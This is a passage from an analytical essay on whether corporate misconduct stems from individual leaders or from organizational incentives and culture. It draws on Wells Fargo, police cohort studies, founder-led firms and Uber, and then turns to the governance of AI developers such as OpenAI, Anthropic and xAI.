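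The effect of past losses also changed sign in two further checks, with each past loss predicting slightly fewer future ones. Assadi considers these checks less reliable, partly because one of them drops 73% of the firms. But that check is informative because it gives each firm its own constant, and so compares the firm with itself over time. A firm with many past losses may keep losing cases because it has always been riskier than others, rather than because one loss makes the next more likely. Either explanation would justify using the firm's record to forecast losses, but someone trying to reform the firm would need to know which was right.

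### When other managers stay

Wrongdoing can also persist after a leader leaves because most of the company's managers stay. Kowaleski and colleagues found that branch supervisors affected advisers' misconduct more than firms did, and few supervisors leave just because the chief executive has. If five bad supervisors are responsible for most of a brokerage's violations, the violations will continue under a new chief executive, and an observer who knows only that the leader changed will blame the company's culture.

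Time can help to separate these explanations. Suppose a company has $E_t$ more violations a year than similar companies, $t$ years after its leader left. Let $F$ be the part that belongs to the company, $P$ the part due to managers who were there at the start, and $q$ the share of those managers who leave each year. If their replacements are no worse than managers elsewhere, then

$$E_t = F + P(1-q)^t$$

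Suppose a company has 10 extra violations a year and loses 15% of its managers annually. If the managers are entirely to blame, the excess falls to 8.5 after one year, 4.4 after five and 2.0 after ten. If the company itself is entirely to blame, the excess stays at 10. The two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart after a year, because a company that averages 10 violations will often record 7 or 13 by chance. After ten years the difference should be obvious, unless the company has changed in other ways.

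The culture scores in *Set in Stone* pass this test fairly well. After ten years, 57% of the gap between the top and bottom quarters remained, but if 15% of managers left each year, only about 20% would still be there. Individual managers could explain the remaining persistence only if newcomers resembled the people they replaced, and the evidence on hiring and attrition suggests that they often do. This still fits the bad barrel explanation, since the pattern continues after individuals leave, but it means that a company might change by hiring differently even if it kept the same pay schemes and rules.

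There is no equally good test of whether violations persist after leaders leave. Assadi's firm-level models include each firm's size, ownership and type of business, but not who managed it. Some of the firms that kept losing cases may have had the same managers for all fifteen years.

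## Can incentives produce wrongdoing whoever is in charge?

A company's pay scheme can outlast all its managers, because it stays in force until somebody changes it. The bad barrel explanation covers incentives as well as culture, and the two draw newcomers into misconduct in different ways. Incentives are what an organization pays for, promotes people for or punishes, while culture is what its members see as normal. A bank clerk who expects to lose her job for opening too few accounts has a reason to fake some, even if all her colleagues disapprove. If she sees colleagues she respects faking accounts, she may copy them even though she gains nothing.

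An incentive should also lose its force soon after the company withdraws it, whereas a norm can last as long as the people who learned it. In practice the two are hard to separate, because newcomers learn what a company considers normal partly by watching whom it promotes. In *Bad apples or corrupting barrels?*, an opinion piece based on cases at Dutch and other European banks, Scholten and Ellemers (2016) list unequal rewards within trading teams, a poor moral climate and bad ways of handling errors among the causes of traders' misconduct.

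### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Branch staff at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay 185 million dollars to settle investigations into the practice, which involved as many as 2.1 million accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The fullest description of the case is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors produced with the law firm Shearman & Sterling after 100 interviews. The directors were not neutral, since one of them, according to a California State Assembly background paper, chaired the board's Risk Committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argues that they treated the board too leniently.

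The branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, whose leaders set higher sales goals each year. They often knew the goals were out of reach, and spoke of "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Head office passed the goals down to every branch and ranked managers against each other daily. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Bankers who missed their goals risked a poor review, and sometimes dismissal.

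Employees who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses. This makes sense, because few people would risk their job for 250 dollars a quarter unless they already feared being fired. Some moved customers' money into new accounts without permission to make it look as if the customers were using them. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts opened between 2011 and 2015 where this might have happened.

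The problem began before the leaders who lost their jobs over it took charge. Internal investigators counted 63 cases of staff manipulating sales figures in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004, when Richard Kovacevich was chief executive. Better detection may explain part of this rise, because the bank set up a task force on the problem in 2002. John Stumpf succeeded Kovacevich in 2007, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run regional banking since 2002, became head of the Community Bank that year.

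### Misconduct fell before the leaders left

The table shows changes in leaders, incentives and controls alongside what happened to misconduct. An account counts as funded if the customer has deposited more than a trivial sum. A low share of funded accounts suggests that staff were opening accounts customers didn't want.

| Period | Leaders | Incentives | Controls | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
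| 2000–2004 | Kovacevich | January sales campaign from 2003 | Task force and ethics training from 2002 | Cases rise from 63 to a projected 680 a year |
| 2007–2013 | Stumpf, with Tolstedt at the Community Bank | Goals become harder to reach | Risk staff answer mainly to the divisions they check | Allegations rise from 288 to 1,469 a quarter; funded accounts fall below 80% by 2012 |
| 2013 to early 2016 | The same | Goals grow more slowly; daily rankings end in 2014 | Closer scrutiny | Allegations fall to 958 a quarter; funded accounts pass 95% |
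| Mid-2016 to 2017 | Tolstedt and Stumpf leave; Tim Sloan takes over | Sales goals end; new bonuses reward customer service | Risk staff move to head office | No comparable figures |
| 2018–2026 | Sloan, then Charlie Scharf from 2019 | No return to sales goals reported | Federal Reserve caps the bank's size until 2025 | Regulators find failings in other divisions |

The years from 2013 to early 2016 are the most informative, because allegations fell by about a third while Stumpf and Tolstedt were still in charge, so a change of leader cannot explain the fall. The bank eased its goals, which gave staff less reason to cheat. But it also tightened its scrutiny at about the same time, and the Los Angeles Times exposed the practice in late 2013, so staff had more reason to fear being caught. The improvement was also incomplete. The Community Bank's dismissals for sales violations fell from 1,327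 in 2014 to 960 in 2015, but the 483 in the first five months of 2016 amount to nearly 1,160 a year.

Regional managers also made a difference, although they all worked under the same head office. Shelley Freeman, whom witnesses described as an aggressive sales manager, ran Los Angeles until 2009. The share of funded accounts there was below the bank's average while she was in charge and above it after she left. She then moved to Florida, where the share had dropped to about 71% by September 2012, compared with 77% for the whole Community Bank. It looks as if she took her management style with her, but the figures do not show how Florida compared before she arrived. Her successor in Los Angeles improved training and began to recognize staff for customer service as well as sales, but Los Angeles became the centre of the fake funding under him. Even so, consultants found that its share of funded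 accounts had improved even without the suspect accounts.

Pam Conboy took Arizona from last place to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure, including several calls a day about results. Arizona and California had the most suspect accounts per employee. The sales goals evidently did more harm under some managers than others, which is a match effect.

We can learn much less about causes from the events of 2016. Tolstedt left at the end of July, the bank announced the end of sales goals in September, Stumpf resigned in October, and the new bonus plan began in January 2017. The bank also moved 4,100 risk staff from its divisions to head office in 2016. With so many changes within six months, we could not tell which of them mattered even if we had perfect figures on misconduct.

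### The asset cap

In 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The cap made weak controls expensive for the bank's owners, which gave its leaders an incentive to repair them. The bank was also to replace four directors that year, according to the title of the Federal Reserve's announcement, cited in a letter by Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee.

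The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap in June 2025, after Wells Fargo had improved its governance and risk management and outside reviewers had assessed the work. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026 and said the repairs had taken nearly a decade (Federal Reserve, 2026). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that the bank then had no public consent orders left, but Sanneh, in *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*, counts one remaining public enforcement action.

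The Federal Reserve imposed the cap more than a year after Sloan replaced Stumpf, and kept it when Scharf took over from Sloan, so replacing the chief executive clearly did not satisfy the regulator. But the conditions for lifting the cap concerned the bank's controls, so its removal is evidence that the controls improved, and little evidence of how often branch staff now break the rules.

Other parts of the bank also had problems that sales goals for checking accounts cannot explain. Two orders from 2011, which the Federal Reserve (2025) closed in February 2025, concerned mortgages. Another regulator issued an order in 2021 over the bank's treatment of struggling home-loan customers, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*. Weak central controls could have contributed to all these failings. The directors' investigation blames a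 decentralized structure in which the motto for division heads was "run it like you own it". The bank inherited that structure from Norwest, with which it merged in 1998.

### Bankers and coin tosses

A laboratory experiment can hold incentives constant and change only what people have in mind. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, did this with about 200 bank employees, at a time when the public blamed the business culture of banking for recent frauds. Participants tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing that they could win more money by lying. The researchers first reminded some of them of their profession and used the others as a control group.

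Nobody could tell whether any one participant had lied, but an honest group should report wins on about half of its tosses. The control group was honest on average, but according to Cohn (2015), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, a significant proportion of the group that had thought about banking cheated. Both groups were offered the same money, so a higher bonus cannot explain the gap. Similar reminders had no such effect on students or on employees in other industries, which Bownds (2014), in *Banking*, lists as manufacturing, telecoms and pharmaceuticals.

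Maréchal says in Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* that the key question is whether banking makes people dishonest or attracts people who already are. Both groups were bankers, so attraction alone can't explain why the group that got the reminder cheated more. But the reminder might have brought out something the bankers already had when they entered the industry. Maréchal and his colleagues had found that prisoners also cheated more after being reminded of their criminal past, which has nothing to do with an employer's culture.

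Later attempts to repeat the result with other groups of bankers did not find the effect. The original sample was small enough for chance to matter. If each group had 100 people, it made 1,000 tosses, and the standard error of the difference between two honest groups' shares of wins would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

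Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than 4.4 points about once in twenty experiments. Alternatively, the effect may have been real at the first bank, and other banks may have different norms. That would fit the idea that culture belongs to particular companies, but it would undermine the original conclusion about the whole banking industry. Either way, the experiment only weakly supports the claim that a bank's culture makes its staff dishonest.

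### Chicago's police recruits

The Chicago police offer a better test of whether newcomers learn misconduct from those around them, because a lottery decided which training class most recruits joined. Frake and Harmon (2023), in *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct*, followed 11,121 officers from 266 classes between 1980 and 2017. Applicants received random numbers, and the department invited them in numerical order as places opened. Anyone who could not start on the assigned date had to reapply, so recruits could not choose their classmates.

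Frake and Harmon measured each recruit's exposure by the number of misconduct complaints against the recruit's classmates during training. They then estimated

$$\text{Complaints}_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{CohortComplaints}_i + \delta X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where the outcome is the number of complaints against officer $i$ in a later year $t$, and $X_{it}$ includes a constant for the year in which the class started. This compares officers with others who trained at about the same time, mostly under the same instructors.

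Officers received 0.55 complaints a year on average. An officer exposed to about 25 more complaints against classmates (one standard deviation) received 0.028 more a year, an increase of 5%, or one extra complaint in 36 years of service. The effect was strongest early in a career and shrank over the first decade, but did not disappear. Officers from classes with more complaints did not make more arrests, so they don't seem to have attracted complaints just by working harder.

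In the second part of the study, Frake and Harmon looked at those officers who later became sergeants. Between 2009 and 2017, 1,173 of them supervised 10,085 officers, nearly all of whom got a new supervisor each January. Officers received 8.4% more complaints when their supervisor's own past complaints were one standard deviation higher. The department did not assign supervisors at random, but Frake and Harmon compared each officer's complaints under different supervisors and found no sign that commanders matched officers with supervisors by their records.

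The supervisor's influence worked like an incentive. Each supervisor writes one review of an officer, at a point in the year that depends on when the officer joined the force. Before the review, a one-standard-deviation difference in the supervisor's record was associated with about 12% more complaints against the officer. After the review, the difference was about 3% and could easily have been due to chance. Officers seem to have behaved as the supervisor wanted while doing so could still improve their review. Classmates' influence, which brought no such reward, lasted for years.

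Frake and Harmon also linked the two stages. Officers received 9.4% more complaints when their supervisor had trained, often decades earlier, in a class with one standard deviation more complaints. With stricter controls for the officers' district and year, the estimate was smaller and only marginally significant. In a mover study, this trait would count as the supervisor's own, even though the department had produced it, and appointing a new police chief would not remove it.

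Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, because investigators upheld only about 9% of them and many offences never led to one. Classmates also stay in touch after training, which may account for some of the effect. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes separate research where officers with a history of misconduct transferred and made their new colleagues more likely to misbehave. Those officers carried the norm with them, as the bad apple explanation predicts.

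### Why most people stay honest

Defenders of the bad apple explanation can point out that most people under the same incentives do not offend. Many Chicago officers from bad classes had clean careers. Wells Fargo's leaders made the same argument. In 2013, when Stumpf learned that the Community Bank had dismissed about 1% of its employees for sales violations, he and Tolstedt took the figure as proof that nearly everyone was behaving well.

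The Wells Fargo investigation rejects this reasoning, because the 1% counted only employees the bank had caught, and it caught another 1% each year. From 2011 to early 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people. If they alone had opened the 1.5 million suspect accounts, each would have opened about 290. Some of those accounts were probably genuine, but many offenders must still have escaped notice.

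High staff turnover made dismissals less effective. In every twelve-month period from 2011 to 2015, at least 30% of the Community Bank's staff left. Suppose that 8% of applicants would fake accounts under the bank's sales pressure, that the bank catches and dismisses a fifth of the fakers each year, and that 35% of staff leave for other reasons. The share of fakers, $s$, then settles where as many leave as join:

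$$(0.35 + 0.20)\,s = 0.08\,(0.35 + 0.20\,s)$$

By this calculation, about 5% of employees would still be faking accounts even though the bank dismissed 1% of its staff every year, much as Wells Fargo did. Character matters in this example, since it determines which 8% give in. Hiring people half as likely to give in would roughly halve the share faking accounts, and so would easing the pressure until only 4% of the same applicants gave in.

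A stronger argument for the individual side is that leaders choose the incentives. Tolstedt understood the danger, writing to Stumpf in 2004 that a bank which rewards its staff for sales per day alone is "asking for trouble". Regional leaders later warned her that the goals were too high, and one witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending the January campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. Another leader might have listened. Her lawyers rejected the directors' findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017), and she did not give the investigators an interview.

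But the incentives also affected who became a leader. The Community Bank regularly promoted people for their sales, so those who rose had done well under the system and had reason to believe in it. Tolstedt held up Conboy as a model and sent other regional leaders to study her methods. If the bank had replaced Tolstedt in 2010 with its most successful regional manager, that manager might well have kept the sales goals or raised them.

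We can therefore learn more from a new leader's record if we also know what the company rewards. If the leader stops rewarding misconduct, offences may fall within a year or two, as they began to at Wells Fargo even without a new leader. If the pressure behind the misconduct comes from competitors or from shareholders who expect growth, as it may for AI developers, even a scrupulous leader will find it hard to remove.

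## What changes when the leader is the founder?

Wells Fargo's sales problem began before John Stumpf took over and eased before he left, so we can consider the bank's incentives separately from its leader. We can't do this for a company that its founder still runs, because the founder hired the first staff, designed the first pay scheme and has been in charge for the company's entire history.

The mover model therefore cannot separate the founder's constant from the company's. If the company has 12 violations a year while similar companies have 3, the model fits equally well whether it assigns the extra 9 to the founder, the company, or partly to each.

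If the founder leaves, an average successor takes over and violations fall to 8, the model assigns 4 of the extra 9 to the founder and 5 to the company. But this split understates the founder's responsibility if the remaining 5 come from managers the founder hired and bonuses the founder designed. Following the founder to a second start-up is less informative than following a hired executive to a new employer, because the founder builds the second company too. If both companies break the rules, the founder may have broken them personally each time or set up the same bonus scheme twice.

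Founders' deaths and illnesses remove one difficulty because nobody chooses when they happen. *Til Death Do Us Part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) compares companies that lost a founding chief executive to death or illness with similar companies whose founders stayed. It examines business policies and performance, but the same design would suit a study of misconduct. Such a study would measure only the influence that ends when the founder leaves, because the company keeps the founder's staff and rules.

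### Early culture and appointments

Part of a founder's influence comes from the company's early culture. In *Set in Stone*, that culture still predicted later culture scores after founders had left. Large shifts in culture are rare. Among S&P 1500 companies between 2002 and 2021, Li and colleagues found only 116 cases where a company moved at least a quarter of the way up or down the culture ranking and stayed there for three years or more. One explanation they draw from economic theory is that staff use a company's past behaviour to judge how to act when no rule covers a situation, so a new leader who announces different values has to act on them for some time before staff are convinced.

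A founder also chooses colleagues. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, measured chief executives' connectedness by how many of the other top executives and directors were appointed during their tenure. Companies with more such appointees were more likely to commit fraud, and their frauds were less likely to be discovered. Appointees made fraud easier to organize and helped to conceal it, and chief executives with more appointees were less likely to lose their jobs if it was discovered.

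These two effects can cancel out in a count of known frauds. If 10% of companies with few appointees commit fraud and investigators catch half of them, 5% will have a known fraud. If 15% of companies with many appointees commit fraud and investigators catch a third of them, 5% will again have a known fraud. The two groups would have the same record, although fraud is 50% more common in the second.

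Khanna and colleagues also looked at ties from earlier jobs, education and membership of the same social organizations, and found no significant effect on fraud. Sharing a background with the chief executive therefore seems to matter less than having been appointed by them. Alternatively, chief executives who choose their colleagues may already be powerful, and that power may make both the appointments and the fraud possible.

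The study covers chief executives in general. At a young company still run by its founder, almost all senior people joined during the founder's tenure, except co-founders and any directors chosen by investors. By the study's measure, the founder is about as connected as a chief executive can be. Directors chosen by investors could offset some of the risk, since they don't owe their seats to the founder.

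Connectedness is a match effect, because a chief executive who moves alone to another company has no appointees there. If the results of Khanna and colleagues carry over to founders, the risk of wrongdoing should fall when a founder leaves and rise again as the successor makes appointments. A forecaster who relied on the founder's personal record or treated the company's risk as constant would miss these changes.

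### Protection from dismissal

Boards are less likely to dismiss founders. Leone and Liu's *Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms* (2010) examined 96 newly public companies with accounting irregularities, alongside a control sample of similar companies. After the irregularity, 29% of founder chief executives left, compared with 49% of other chief executives.

Finance chiefs seem to take more of the blame when the chief executive is a founder. According to the trade magazine CFO, which interviewed Leone, about 65% of finance chiefs overall leave around the time of an irregularity, but more than 80% lose their jobs if the chief executive is a founder. When a founder stayed on, about 60% of finance chiefs left, twice the rate under other chief executives who stayed. The finance chiefs may have been more at fault in these cases. If they were not, a register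 of executives who lost their jobs over false accounts would list the wrong people, and a researcher who tracked finance chiefs to their next employers would include some who had taken the blame for a founder.

A board may keep a founder because nobody else knows the business as well, or because it has no power to do otherwise. Some companies issue two classes of shares, and the founder's class carries more votes. If a founder owns 10% of the shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each, the founder's share of the votes is

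$$\frac{10 \times 10}{10 \times 10 + 90 \times 1} \approx 53\%$$

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used votes of this kind to block several institutional investors who wanted to split the roles of chief executive and chair at the company now called Meta (Bai, Khurana and Wang, 2023, *Patrolling the Securities Laws*).

Voting control also affects what researchers can learn. A founder with most of the votes leaves by choice, because of death or illness, or under pressure too strong to resist even with those votes. In the last case, much else usually changes at the company at the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the founder's departure.

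### Do founder-led companies break more rules?

The evidence on founders gives some support to both the bad-apple and the bad-barrel explanations. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1996), in *Causes and Consequences of Earnings Manipulation*, studied American companies that had faced enforcement action for manipulating their earnings. The chief executive at these companies was more likely to be the founder, but was also more likely to chair the board, and the companies were less likely to have an audit committee or a large outside shareholder. A founder who arranges to be free of oversight is part of the problem, but a hired executive with the same freedom might also have manipulated earnings.

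Bai and colleagues found a more favourable pattern in larger companies. They used freedom of information requests to obtain records of closed investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. Most of these investigations are secret while they last. The SEC investigated an average of 4.4% of S&P 1500 companies a year from 1997 to 2016, and the rate was 0.8 percentage points (18%) higher when the founder was chief executive. Yet founder-led companies were no more likely than others to face accounting enforcement actions or to have to correct overstated profits. They also used discretionary accruals less, and their risk of securities litigation was 11.5% lower.

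If founder-led companies face 18% more investigations but the same number of enforcement actions, each investigation of them is about 15% less likely to lead to action. Bai and colleagues conclude that the SEC is reacting to the founders themselves. Investigations were more likely when the founder was overconfident, had more power than the other executives or attracted more searches on Google. The SEC probably also receives more tips about famous people.

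On this reading, founders are no more dishonest than other leaders and may be less so, since closer scrutiny did not uncover more wrongdoing. The work on connectedness suggests another explanation, that founders surrounded by their own appointees are harder to catch. Shareholders who sue face the same obstacle as the SEC, so the lower litigation risk does not show which explanation is right.

Bai and colleagues also examined companies whose founders left because of death or illness. These companies' likelihood of an SEC investigation fell by 18 percentage points relative to companies that kept their founders. The direction fits their main result, but the size is hard to believe because founder-led companies normally have about a 5% chance of investigation in a year, which cannot fall by 18 points. Perhaps the companies that lost their founders had been under unusual scrutiny, or investigations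 of the comparison companies rose, or the estimate is mostly noise. Even a real drop in investigations would not show that conduct had improved, because the SEC may have lost interest once a famous founder was gone.

Founder-led companies also do better on violations that don't involve accounts, at least for a time. Abebe and Acharya (2022), in *Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations*, studied major environmental violations at S&P 1500 companies between 2009 and 2018. Founder-led companies were less likely to commit any and committed fewer of them. But as companies got older, the relationship reversed, and those led by founders had more violations. Abebe and Acharya expected founders to lose some influence as a company grows beyond what one person can oversee. That explains why the advantage might disappear, but not why founder-led companies would become worse than others. Founders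 who stay in the job for decades may be an unusual group, or boards may find them harder to challenge.

Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. Earlier studies cited in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs* (Nishikawa, 2020) found that founders ran between 40% and 65% of companies when they listed on the stock market, but only about 11% of large listed companies. Most of the founders who had left probably retired, sold up or handed over without scandal. But when a founder leaves after misconduct, the company and its record and habits move from the founder-led group to the other group, whereas a company that dismisses a hired chief executive stays in the same group. Comparisons of large companies therefore make founders look better than they were when their companies were young.

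### What founders have to lose

Nishikawa gives three reasons to expect founders to avoid anything that could destroy their company: they often own a large part of it, plan further ahead than hired executives and feel attached to what they built. Her results for S&P 1500 companies from 2001 to 2014 partly fit this. Founder-led companies took more risk in their operations but less in their finances. In a separate sample of American listed companies, founder-led ones also had a lower risk of being sued.

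The size of a founder's stake is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a large owner also gains more from misconduct that succeeds. Suppose a leader owns a share $s$ of the company. False accounts would raise its value by $G$ if nobody ever exposed them and lower it by $L$ if somebody did. If $p$ is the chance of exposure and $K$ the leader's personal penalty, such as losing the job or going to prison, the leader's expected gain is

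$$s\,[(1-p)\,G - p\,L] - p\,K$$

The stake multiplies the benefits as well as the losses. If the part in brackets is positive, a larger stake makes fraud more tempting.

A long horizon is a better deterrent, because the chance of exposure grows with time. Suppose false accounts add $1 billion to a company's value if they stay hidden and cut it by $3 billion if they are exposed, and the chance of exposure is 5% a year. A leader who owns a fifth of the company and sells all her shares after three years faces a 14% chance of exposure, and could expect to gain about $86 million before any personal penalty. If she stays for fifteen years, the chance rises to 54%, and she could expect to lose about $229 million. On these assumptions, founders have good reason to be honest if they plan to stay, but much less if they plan to sell soon.

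Nishikawa's results also cast some doubt on the importance of ownership. High ownership did not explain founders' pattern of risk-taking, but serving as both chief executive and chair helped explain the levels of overall and financial risk. These are business risks, so the finding may not apply to misconduct. The long-horizon argument also assumes that the company can survive without cheating. If honest accounts would bankrupt it next month, its founder has little left to protect and may feel the loss more than a hired executive.

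### Uber after Travis Kalanick

Uber, the American ride-hailing company, shows what can happen when a founder with strong voting rights leaves in a scandal and the company continues in the same business. Travis Kalanick, one of its founders, ran it from 2010 until June 2017. Early that year, a former engineer, Susan Fowler, wrote that her manager had propositioned her and that the personnel department had refused to punish him properly because he performed well. It also emerged that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally and show them a false version of the app.

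Uber dismissed more than 20 employees in June 2017 after an internal investigation. Two weeks later, several large investors demanded that Kalanick resign, and he did. He kept his seat on the board, and in September he appointed two new directors without consulting the rest of the board. The board then backed a plan to give every share one vote, which took away the extra votes that he and other early shareholders held. Kalanick's voting power had protected him for a long time, but not against investors who were willing to confront him in public.

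His successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, came from the travel company Expedia. He replaced the list of company values, which had included "toe-stepping", with a new one that included doing the right thing. In November 2017 he disclosed that hackers had stolen data on 57 million riders and drivers a year earlier, and that Uber had paid the hackers 100,000 dollars and kept the theft secret. He also dismissed the chief security officer. In 2018, under Khosrowshahi, Uber agreed to pay American states 148 million dollars over the affair, although the concealment began under Kalanick.

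The disclosure is the best evidence for the bad apple explanation. Uber had kept the theft secret for about a year, and a new leader made it public within three months of arriving, while the company still had mostly the same staff and competitors. But this doesn't establish that Kalanick alone was responsible, because the security chief who handled the payment lost his job when Uber disclosed the theft.

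Other facts favour the bad barrel explanation. Kalanick could not have run Greyball alone, since engineers had to build it and local managers had to use it. The personnel department's response to Fowler suggests that it put performance before the rules. Some problems continued after he left. In November 2019, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence after finding that unauthorized drivers had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips by putting their photographs on other drivers' accounts. In its 2019 annual report, which Li and colleagues quote, Uber wrote that its workplace culture and "forward-leaning approach" had created operational, compliance and cultural challenges, and that failing to address them would harm the business. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence of how much of the old culture remained.

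Most of the people and rewards behind these problems dated from Kalanick's time, so evidence that the company was at fault doesn't rule out that its founder was too. It is equally hard to tell what caused the improvements, because between 2017 and 2019 Uber changed its chief executive, its voting rules and several directors, took on a large new investor and listed its shares. Li and colleagues find that large changes in culture are rare and tend to accompany broader changes like these in a company's organization or surroundings. Even a complete count of Uber's violations, with the date each one happened, could not show how many Khosrowshahi would have prevented if Kalanick had kept his votes.

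## Which explanation fits founder-led AI developers?

Uber replaced its founder with an outsider, so we can roughly compare the company before and after. Among OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, only Google DeepMind has replaced its leader for more than a few days since 2020. AI developers' conduct is also harder to measure than Uber's, because many of their safety commitments are voluntary. A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about testing, securing, reporting on or withholding its AI models. Breaking one is usually legal, so no regulator records it. A forecaster wants to know a developer's safety reliability, which is how likely it is to keep these commitments when doing so means giving something up.

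### Who runs the developers, and who can remove them

| Developer | Leader in late November 2026 | Founder? | Who can remove the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Co-founder | The directors, whom a nonprofit foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Co-founder, with six others | The directors, most of whom an independent trust elects |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Founder | In effect, only Musk |
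| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Co-founder | In effect, only Zuckerberg |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | No | The chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet |

Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its CEO in August 2026 and became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links the restructuring to delayed models and a string of departures, not to safety. Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, had been at DeepMind since 2012 (Business Standard, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). This was a much smaller change than the one at Uber, because a long-serving insider took over and Hassabis stayed on as chair.

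Musk has the most secure position. SpaceX bought xAI in a deal announced in February 2026, according to NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?*. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, report that only holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him. By November he had about 85% of the votes, partly because SpaceX gave him voting rights on shares he has yet to earn, according to CNA's *Musk’s pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*. Zuckerberg uses the more usual method of holding most of Meta's votes, which lets him replace any directors who oppose him.

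Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides control between several groups. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly own a company that casts 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trust can't itself dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, but it can replace directors who refuse to, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Each founder gets one vote in deciding how their joint company votes, so Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,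 Elon Musk*.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is less impressed by the trust, and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. Anthropic's founders are therefore hard to remove as a group, although Amodei alone has much less protection than Musk or Zuckerberg.

OpenAI's directors have the formal power to dismiss Altman, but when they used it in 2023, the dismissal lasted less than a week. Nvidia's board came under similar pressure in November 2026, after co-founder Jensen Huang left. Several investors urged it to reconsider, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia*.

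### Altman at OpenAI and Y Combinator

If a company's reliability on safety comes from its leader's character, leaders who have worked at several organizations should behave similarly at each. Altman ran Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, from 2014 to 2019, and has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he was not "consistently candid" with directors, as Entrepreneur Middle East's *From Steve Jobs to Jensen Huang* recounts. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), and he returned within five days under a reconstituted board.

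Some of Altman's closest colleagues had complained about him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in 2025 that he had sent other directors a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified in April 2026 that she had been concerned about his leadership. Both still signed the staff letter calling for his return, and Murati has since said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him.

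中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) retells an older complaint from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. After OpenAI made a deal with Microsoft in 2019, some members of Dario Amodei's team believed Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had described to them. Altman did not take part in the book, and before it came out he wrote that some people were intent on twisting things.

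The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman said at the time that he should have handled a dispute with one former director with more grace and care. Helen Toner, a member of the old board, said two months later that he had repeatedly misled directors, including about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, answered by citing the review. Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI did not publish the full report.

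Altman's departure from Y Combinator is also disputed, and The New Yorker revisited it in an April 2026 investigation. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham had asked Altman to leave. Graham replied in 2024 that nobody had fired Altman. He said Y Combinator had asked Altman to choose between its presidency and OpenAI, and Altman chose OpenAI. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Altman saying that the job taught him to take many interests into account and to be a reliable partner.

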